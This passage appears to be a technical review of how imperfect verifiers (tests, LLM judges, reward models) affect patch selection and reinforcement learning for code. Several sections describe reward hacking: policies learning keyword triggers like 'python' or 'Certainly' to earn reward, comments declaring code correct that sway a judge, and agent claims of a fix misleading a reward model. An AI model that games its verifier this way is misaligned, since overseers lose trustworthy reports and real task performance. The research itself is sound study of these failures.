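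Such ties are common, and Jain and colleagues identify them as the tests' main limitation. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many passed on the original, buggy code, so they didn't reproduce the issue. Others failed on the official fix, mostly because of errors in the tests.

The researchers call a test toxic if it passes incorrect patches and fails correct ones. A test that expects the wrong median for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would do this. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests on some issues, which can be enough to rank a wrong patch first when few of the other tests separate the candidates. Discarding patches with low reward-model scores at the start offers some protection, because a toxic test can't promote a patch that has already been discarded. Without this step,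 the combination resolved 49.8% of the benchmark's 500 issues instead of 51.0%, a difference of only six issues.

To find out what the reward model relied on, the researchers trained another version that saw the patch but not the trajectory. Its selections resolved 37.6% of the issues, compared with 42.8% for the full version, so the trajectory helped on balance. In one example, however, the reward model approved an incorrect patch for the mathematics library SymPy. It gave the most attention to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue, fixed it and handled the edge cases.

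Jain and colleagues conclude that an agent's written reasoning can mislead the verifier. Their ablation shows only that the verifier uses the trajectory. This one example is the only evidence that the reasoning misled it, and attention is an uncertain guide to what caused a verdict. Moon and colleagues' experiment, which added comments declaring the code correct, is stronger evidence for the same concern. Withholding the trajectory, as Raghavendra and colleagues do, removes this influence, but in R2E-Gym it would have lowered the reward model's score by five points.

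Iyengar reused the R2E-Gym patches and reward-model scores. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches that scored above 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The reward model had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches, and there was no second patch to replace them. The threshold may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch. To resolve the most issues, it was best to use no threshold for one attempt, a low one for two, and a higher one for four or more.

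Iyengar also found that the scores separated correct from incorrect patches better over the whole benchmark (AUC 0.79) than within a single issue (0.75). The reward model gives higher scores on easy issues, where more of the patches are correct. This raises the overall AUC but doesn't help to choose between two patches for the same issue, so the relevant measure for a verifier used for selection is its AUC within each task.

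Later systems have surpassed R2E-Gym's absolute scores, and the paper's own comparison already lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% with a single attempt. The comparison between the verifiers is still useful because they all chose from the same patches.

### When each verifier ranks better

In a more recent comparison, model-based verifiers did slightly better than tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had two models write 16 patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified, then compared several ways of selecting one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and rubrics, and GPT-5 was the judge.

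| Method of selection | Issues resolved, patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Model-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge reading the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The judge beat the tests by six issues on Qwen3-Coder's patches, too few to rank the two methods. Its lead on Qwen3-32B's patches was larger. But the tests were at a disadvantage. The researchers describe scoring patches only on the model-written test file, without regression tests, which accounted for much of the improvement in R2E-Gym. If the agent failed to produce a usable test file, every patch for that issue scored 0, so the choice was effectively random.

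These results concern tests that a model wrote for the task. When a project or benchmark supplies sound tests of the required behavior, those tests should rank candidates better than a judge, because a failed test shows a definite fault. But they can't rank programs that pass equally many of them. This problem grows with the strength of the model that writes the programs, as the rise from 1.5% to 31% on HumanEval shows. A judge is more useful in that situation because it can give such programs different scores and consider requirements that the tests leave out.

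A judge adds less to the tests when it accepts the same wrong programs as they do. If their errors are independent, the ratios r multiply. The tests in the first table have r = 0.05 and the judge has r = 0.445 / 0.88 = 0.51, so their combined r is 0.025. On the task with 2% correct candidates, requiring both to accept would raise the precision from 29% to 45%. But a wrong program that passes the tests usually has a subtle fault, which the judge is also more likely to miss. If the judge accepted 80% of those programs instead of 44.5%, the precision would rise only to 31%.

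## How verifier errors change the reward in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a false positive reinforces a wrong program and also changes the advantages of the other programs sampled for the same task. The harm depends on how often the verifier errs and whether its errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### One group of eight programs

Written as a formula, with r for the rewards of the whole group, the GRPO advantage of rollout i is:

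A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If a group of eight programs has two correct and six wrong, a perfect check gives a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. If a judge also accepts three of the wrong programs, the mean rises to 0.625 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

| Verifier | Correct programs | Wrong programs it accepts | Wrong programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
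| Perfect check | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Judge with three false positives | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Judge that accepts all eight | 0 | 0 | none |

The three false positives cut the advantage of the correct programs by more than half. The false positives also receive 60% of the total positive advantage, because they make up three of the five accepted programs. The update still favors correct programs on average, since the six wrong programs have a mean advantage of −0.26. But the update can't shift the policy from the accepted wrong programs toward the correct ones, because all five have the same advantage.

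The policy learns nothing from a group of eight programs if the judge accepts them all, or if all eight are wrong and a perfect check rejects them. If the judge accepts one of eight wrong programs, that program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the group's whole update promotes a wrong program. False positives can therefore do the most damage on tasks that the policy can't yet solve.

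### How the two error rates scale the signal

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a program is correct, so the same FPR and FNR apply to every program. Let r* be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is:

E[r | r*] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r*

An incorrect program gets FPR on average and a correct one gets 1 − FNR. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant FPR, because every program in the group receives it:

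E[r_i − mean(r)] = J × (r*_i − mean(r*)), where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Verifier errors therefore multiply the expected learning signal, before the division by the standard deviation, by Youden's index, J. This is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect programs equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect programs more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its gradient corrections on the same two rates.

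The error rates reported earlier give low values of J for several judges. Qwen3-1.7B had a J of about 0.44 on its own LiveCodeBench programs. GPT-4-turbo had 0.22 on Java and 0.11 on Python. Llama-3.1-8B had 0.10 with the strict prompt and 0.05 with the balanced one.

### What division by the standard deviation changes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with the full GRPO formula and large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect programs is:

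gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q × (1 − q))

Here q is the share of all programs that the verifier accepts. In the group of eight, the perfect check gives a gap of 1 / 0.433 = 2.31. The judge with three false positives has a J of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 / 0.484 = 1.03. If the judge had instead rejected one of the two correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, J would still be 0.5, but the gap would be 1.51.

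Two verifiers with the same J can therefore give signals of different strength. The standard deviation σ is largest when the verifier accepts half the programs. If most programs are wrong, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do, because they move the acceptance rate toward one half. If most programs are correct, false negatives weaken it more for the same reason. Dividing by σ never changes the sign of the gap, because σ is positive.

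### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues use this gap to model how the share of incorrect answers to a task, p, changes during training. In its simplest form, with η as the learning rate, their equation is:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except the minus sign and J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns. If J is 0, p doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change the value p approaches.

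This conclusion holds only if the policy produces a correct answer at least occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, and if training omits the KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, p settles at an intermediate value that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy and also slows training.

The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They ran the tests, then randomly flipped the resulting rewards at chosen error rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

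| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory in every row, but the runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy rewards would have caught up with the one trained with clean rewards. At J = 0.7, the model was still 2.2 points behind.

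At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues predict the opposite for late training, although they take this result as support for their predictions. They predict that errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them, so the run with only false positives should eventually do better.

The gap formula is a more natural explanation for the result, because most of this model's programs were wrong. If the model solved 12.8% of attempts on every problem, the gap would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the average gaps would be closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, because 73% of the groups in the false-negative run would contain no accepted program. The measured difference is also small, about eight validation problems.

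### Random errors and errors that recur

Rad and colleagues drew a new random error for each program, but a real verifier often repeats its errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the task or on other features of the answer. An error confined to one task affects the policy differently from one that the policy can trigger on any task, so systematic errors must be divided further to understand their effect on training.

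| Structure of the error | Example | What the policy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, redrawn at each encounter | A judge gives different verdicts on the same program | Nothing consistent |
| Fixed to a task | A suite with only odd-length lists accepts the faulty median function | The wrong program for that task |
| Triggered by a property of the answer | A judge accepts more programs with a comment declaring them correct | To produce that property on every task |

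Random errors tend to cancel out as the policy sees more examples, and their rates stay constant during training. An error tied to a particular task pushes the policy in the same direction each time that task comes up. If something in the answer triggers the error, the false-positive rate can rise from a few percent to nearly 100% as the policy learns to produce the trigger.

An average J is also less informative to a developer when errors are fixed to a task. GRPO compares programs only within a task, so the direction of learning on each task depends on the verifier's J for that task. For example, if the policy writes only the correct and the faulty median function, a test with the wrong expected median gives a J of −1 on this task, even if J is close to 1 on all the others.

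### Four kinds of random noise on MBPP

Random errors also differ in how many verdicts they change at once. Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds on MBPP, where each program's reward was the share of its three tests that it passed. They reversed test results with a set probability, with new random errors each time a task came up. Depending on the kind, one reversal affected a single result, all results for one program, one test for all 16 programs in the group, or every result in the group. The table shows the best validation reward with a 10% chance of reversal.

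| What each reversal affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Noise shared by the whole group did less harm than noise that hit programs separately. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is an algebraic reason to expect it. Reversing every result turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is:

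E[A′] = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

Both error rates equal p here, so J = 1 − 2p. The relative order of the programs is either preserved or exactly reversed, and it is correct on average as long as p is below one half.

Noise that affects each program separately can also give equally correct programs different rewards. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change. If each reward instead has a separate 10% chance of being reversed, the judge rejects at least one program in 81% of such groups. If it rejects only one, that program gets an advantage of −3.87. These false signals average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

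Plesner and colleagues varied the noise rate only for whole-group reversals, using three to six runs of Qwen3 8B per rate. The table averages two evaluations late in training.

| Chance of reversal | J | Average reward | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
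| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

At 50% noise, where J is 0, the average fell to 0.355 and varied widely between runs. The policy still learned something, since its best reward averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The noise never changed the −0.25 penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could learn the format even when the test results carried no information.

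According to the current version of the paper, these results don't establish a general noise threshold, because the intervals include larger losses and cover only variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems. The experiment also used an unusually harmless kind of error. A real judge would have to accept every wrong program in a group and reject every correct one to fully reverse the group's rewards.

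In another experiment, the false-negative rate was the probability that the verifier rejected all the correct programs in a group, and the false-positive rate was the probability that it accepted all the wrong ones. If exactly one of these happens, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates doesn't change how likely either outcome is, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for advice to prioritize precision, but its current version explains why the experiment's design can't support such advice. Rad and colleagues flipped each program's reward separately, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

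### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

The policy could not exploit any of this noise. Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors outside code, in arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could add verifier errors of any kind and still measure true performance. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the share of new problems that each model then solved in a single attempt.

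| Error added to the exact check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
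| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. The researchers classify these runs as delayed, but OLMo hadn't caught up by the end of training. Its result also shows that false positives aren't always more harmful than false negatives at equal J. OLMo did worse when half of the correct answers were rejected than when half of the wrong ones were accepted, whereas Qwen did slightly worse in the second case.

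When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer in a group received the same reward, and the models stopped improving but kept what they had learned.

When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of its answer and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. When the keyword was "python", the policy wrote something resembling a Python program, made up its output and gave that as the answer. The reward reinforced this way of answering along with the keyword, and performance collapsed.

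To predict which triggers cause a collapse, the researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the starting model's answers that contain the trigger, with all answers scored by the exact check. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same question. The researchers then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run.

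| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers that appeared with correct answers led to a plateau. The trigger "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but was rarer, and the policy stopped using it before it could dominate its outputs.

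The false-positive rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the result. The phrase "Reason step by" ruined the training even though it appeared in only about an eighth of the answers at the start, while randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered the same model's score by six points. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse because the rewards pushed them consistently toward answers that were too high or too low.

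The policy must also be able to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it.

Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of task, the policy can't avoid the false negatives and can't learn that kind of task.

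### How a misleading comment might affect training

A judge's weaknesses usually can't be exploited as reliably as these keywords. For example, Moon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B is more lenient toward Python programs with a comment declaring the code correct. If a policy's programs are correct 30% of the time, this judge would accept 26% of them without the comment and 54% with it. A correct program without the comment would pass only 49% of the time, so at this stage the policy would gain more reward from adding the comment than from fixing every bug in its programs.

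Once every program has the comment, it gives none of them an advantage. The judge's J on these programs is 0.41, slightly higher than the 0.33 without the comment, so correct programs would still earn more reward on average. This trigger alone should not cause a collapse or a complete plateau. However, the calculation assumes that the acceptance rates stay fixed, and the policy may find other properties that make the judge more likely to accept a program, or learn to write the kinds of wrong program that the judge tends to accept.

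### Whether noisy rewards are tolerable or destructive

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang) seem to reach conflicting conclusions about noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two concern different kinds of error, and the papers' details largely support this.

According to their survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. These reversals resemble the whole-group reversals on MBPP, which preserve the order of the answers on average. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. A wrong reference answer causes the same error each time the task is used, and the policy is likely to repeat the mistake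 that earns the reward. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Even the destructive result is much milder than the collapses in the arithmetic experiments. It is also milder than expected from J alone, since a verifier with only wrong reference answers should reverse learning on every task. The theory treats each task separately, so it leaves out both what the policy learns across tasks, such as how to format an answer, and what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

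A model's prior knowledge can greatly affect how much its score improves during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One suggested explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark during its original training. In the code experiments by Rad and colleagues, random rewards added only 0.6 points, so this effect can't explain their results.

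The kind of error doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Their training used a KL penalty, which makes where training ends up depend on J, and omitted clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test. Random noise can therefore do substantial harm too, and a noise tolerance measured on one model and training setup may not hold for another.

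Results from experiments with random verifier errors are optimistic for a model that judges code, because more training won't average out the judge's systematic errors.

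## What happened when models were trained on judge rewards and on weak tests

In the experiments below, researchers trained models on the verdicts of real verifiers, so the rewards contained those verifiers' own errors rather than randomly flipped verdicts. They also evaluated each trained model on separate problems, using tests or known answers.

| Experiment | Model trained | Training tasks | Reward | Runs | Independent check |
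|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 374 MBPP problems | A judge's predictions of test results | 1 per judge, 4 with executed tests | Executed tests on 90 other problems |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Issues from code repositories | Tests, a reward model, or both | Not stated | Tests on SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks |
| Zhang | Three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 250 MBPP problems | Original or extended tests | 5 per model and reward | Extended tests on 292 other problems |
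| Zhou (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K questions | The model's own verdicts | 3 | Exact match with the correct answer |

### A judge in place of executed tests

In two of their MBPP runs, Plesner and colleagues had a judge predict the result of each test instead of executing it. The judges were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The prompt left out the task description, so the judge's errors came from mispredicting what the program would return, not from misreading the task. Both judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so an error on a given program would tend to recur. An unreadable answer counted as a failed test.

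The table shows the average reward on the validation problems, measured by running the tests.

| Reward during training | Best | Step of best result | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 0.900 | 209 (average) | 0.884 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so even the run with the 4B judge ended well above its starting point. Early in training, the model often ran out of tokens before finishing its answer, so some of that gain may come from learning to finish in time rather than from writing better code.

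Each judge was used in only one run, so the small loss under the 30B judge is uncertain. The best scores of the four runs with executed tests had a standard deviation of 0.010. If another such run varied as much as those four, its best score would have a 95% probability of falling between about 0.863 and 0.937. The 30B judge's 0.871 is within that range, but the 4B judge's 0.704 is far below it. The 4B result is also worse than the 0.817 that the same model averaged when every reward in a group had a 40% chance of reversal.

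After step 39, the validation reward in the 4B run declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. This is the usual sign of overoptimization, in which a policy gets better at earning the reward and worse at the task. Plesner and colleagues say only that the curves are consistent with overoptimization, because the judge scored solutions to training problems while executed tests scored solutions to validation problems. A policy can improve on its training problems and get worse on others even when every reward is correct. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on executed tests in the same study, peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. However, Qwen3 8B, also trained on executed tests, lost only 1.6 points after its peak, so the judge is the more likely cause of the decline in the 4B run.

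Comparing the judge's reward with the true reward on the same training problems would be more informative. The researchers ran the tests on the judged programs to calculate the judge's precision and recall, and these are enough to recover the true pass rate:

true pass rate = acceptance rate × precision / recall

Here, recall is the share of passing test results that the judge predicts correctly, or one minus the false-negative rate. If the true pass rate fell on the training problems while the judge's acceptance rate rose, a difference between the two sets of problems could not explain the gap.

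Both judges had recall above 90%, but the 4B judge had lower precision. High recall alone doesn't make a judge safe to use as a reward, since a judge that accepted every program would have 100% recall. The lower precision doesn't show how much worse the 4B judge was, because each judge scored programs from a different policy, and precision falls when fewer of the programs are correct. Running both judges on the same saved programs would separate the quality of the judges from the quality of the policies.

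The judge runs may differ from the runs with executed tests in more than the judges' error rates, because the training code had two versions and the surviving records don't show which one each judge run used. One version gave a reward of 0 to an answer without a code block and guaranteed a small positive reward for any properly formatted program. The other gave −0.25 to an answer without a code block and didn't guarantee a positive reward for proper formatting.

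### Adding a learned score to the tests

Shum and colleagues trained a reward model for software engineering tasks, called SWE-RM, on about 100,000 agent trajectories. It accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, because a limit of 32,000 would have let it score only 12.5% of the trajectories. Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0%.

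The researchers then used the score as a reward for training an agent. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B after supervised training on agent trajectories, and sampled 16 rollouts per issue. They used Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which calculates advantages as GRPO does but limits the size of each update over whole answers instead of single tokens. The combined reward adds the reward model's score s, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

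- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails the tests
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A patch that passes the tests earns at least 1, and a patch that fails earns at most 1, so the reward model can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. This limits the harm from its false positives when at least one patch in the group passes.

If all 16 patches fail the tests, the reward model's scores alone determine the advantages. Suppose the reward model gives one failing patch 0.9 and the other fifteen 0.1. With rewards from tests alone, the agent would learn nothing from the group. With the combined reward, the patch that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would get from the test-only reward if it were the only patch to pass. The update is useful if the patch is correct and the tests are faulty, or if the patch is closer to a correct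 fix than the others. If the patch only looks convincing, the same advantage reinforces a false positive. The researchers removed issues that were too hard or too easy for the agent, which should make groups in which every patch fails less common.

After training, the agent with the combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. The agent trained on the reward model alone improved faster at first but finished with a weaker result than the agent with the combined reward. The researchers also trained an agent with a poorly calibrated reward model, whose scores did not match the actual chance of success well. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

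| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 issues, and the paper reports neither the number of training runs nor a confidence interval. The combination came first on all five benchmarks, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but the same trained agent produced all five scores. SWE-RM alone was about as good as tests alone on the four benchmarks in the table. That result is the best evidence here that a model's score can replace test results as a reward for code. It may not carry over to new kinds of task, because SWE-RM and the agent were both trained on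 issues from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and SWE-RM may have been trained on some of the issues it later scored.

The comparison also doesn't eliminate the need for tests in training, because SWE-RM's training labels came from tests. However, the researchers removed issues that had no successful trajectory, since overly strict tests often cause this.

### Whether calibration explains failed training

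A reward model that improved selection did not always work well for training. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one, verifier A, went smoothly, but training with the other, verifier B, was unstable and eventually collapsed.

Selection depends only on which candidate gets the highest score, whereas training uses the scores of all the candidates. The researchers therefore compared two further measures. Verifier A had an AUC of 0.764 and verifier B had 0.669, so B more often scored a failed trajectory above a successful one. They also measured calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the trajectories that score 0.7 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts trajectories into ten groups by score and averages the mismatch:

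ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct in group m − average score in group m|

Here n_m is the number of trajectories in group m and n is the total. The ECE was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

Shum and colleagues argue that each measure corresponds to a different training problem. If an incorrect trajectory has the highest score, it gets the most reinforcement. A low AUC means many pairs of trajectories push the policy in the wrong direction, and poor calibration biases the size of the updates. They also claim that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true outcome would.

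That last claim is incorrect as stated. If 40% of the trajectories are correct, a reward model that gives every trajectory a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but all the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing. Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving every score makes a calibrated model underconfident but leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. When the score is the whole reward, training depends on how the verifier orders and spaces the attempts at the same issue. Calibration matters more in the combined reward, because the size of the score determines how much it counts relative to the fixed 1 point for passing the tests.

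The experiment can't separate calibration from the other possible causes. Verifiers A and B each trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several models and task collections, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from one outside model and one collection. The poorly calibrated reward model in the benchmark comparison trained on only 5,000 trajectories, about a twentieth of SWE-RM's data, and also had a lower AUC.

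Training an agent with each of two other reward models in the study would show much more clearly whether calibration itself matters. Changing the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the ECE from 0.080 to 0.349 but lowered the AUC only from 0.805 to 0.778. The paper does establish that a reward model's success at selection is not enough to predict its effect on training.

### Training on the original MBPP tests

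Zhang tested whether weak tests do similar damage. Zhang trained each model on either the original MBPP tests or the extra tests from MBPP+, using the same 250 tasks, random seeds and number of steps for both. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing its design and analysis in writing before collecting the data.

Each run lasted 400 steps, with eight rollouts per group, answers of at most 640 tokens and no KL penalty. The 292 test problems came from MBPP and HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. Zhang scored the models' answers with the extra tests only, which should, if anything, favor the models trained on extra tests.

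For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the main model, the training rollouts divided as follows:

| | Trained on original tests | Trained on extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that earned a reward | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Passed both sets of tests | 50.0% | |
| Passed only the original tests | 8.8% | |

Training on the original tests therefore gave a reward 8.37 points higher, and false positives account for all of the difference. (These are false positives according to the extra tests. As the audit described earlier found, only about half were definitely wrong.)

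The higher reward did not correspond to better programs on new problems, but the false positives did no measurable harm either. After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the test problems (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper limit for the loss was 0.75 points.

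This is less reassuring than it seems, because training raised scores by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP test problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 1.5 points would have canceled most of that gain, and even the upper limit of 0.75 is more than a third of it. The result shows that the weak tests didn't badly damage the model, but they may have reduced the gain from training by a fair amount.

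There is no consistent evidence that the harm from weak tests is concentrated on particular problems. On the 47 MBPP test problems whose original tests had let wrong programs through before training, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests did 1.60 points better, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. However, Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five problems accounted for 60% of the difference. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the difference went the other way, at −1.39 points.

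### No growth in false positives

If a policy were learning to exploit the weak tests, false positives should make up a growing share of the rewarded programs, but none of the three models showed such growth. For the Qwen model, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the uncertainty.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
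|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the share of false positives | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |
| Groups whose rewarded programs were all false positives | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Excess of false positives on tasks with known leaks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

The second row counts only groups with at least one rewarded program. In about one in eight of these groups, the update reinforced only false positives.

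False positives remained much more common on tasks whose tests had accepted wrong programs before training (last row). During the Qwen runs, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. New programs sampled from the models as they were before training support this. Zhang looked at 11 wrong outputs that kept earning rewards during training. Among the new programs that passed only the original tests, 9 of the 11 were at least as common as after training (7 to 10, depending on how Zhang combined the models). The policy also didn't converge on one way to pass the tests with wrong code. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang had confirmed as wrong were different.

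But selection can lead to exploitation. An error that the untrained model makes occasionally can become its usual answer once that error earns rewards, as the keywords did in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The key question is whether the errors would have spread with more training.

The original runs were too short to answer this, because a wrong program on a particular task had few chances to earn a reward more than once. The 2,821 false positives in the five Qwen runs were 8.82% of the rollouts, which implies about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups of eight. That is about three groups for each of the 250 tasks.

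Zhang therefore ran a second preregistered experiment with 800 steps, using the DeepSeek and Llama models and three seeds for each reward. The share of programs that passed both sets of tests rose throughout, by about 0.8 and 1.3 points per 100 steps, so the policies were still learning. The share of groups whose rewarded programs were all false positives didn't grow in either model. The experiment could reliably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek, but it was much less sensitive for Llama and would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

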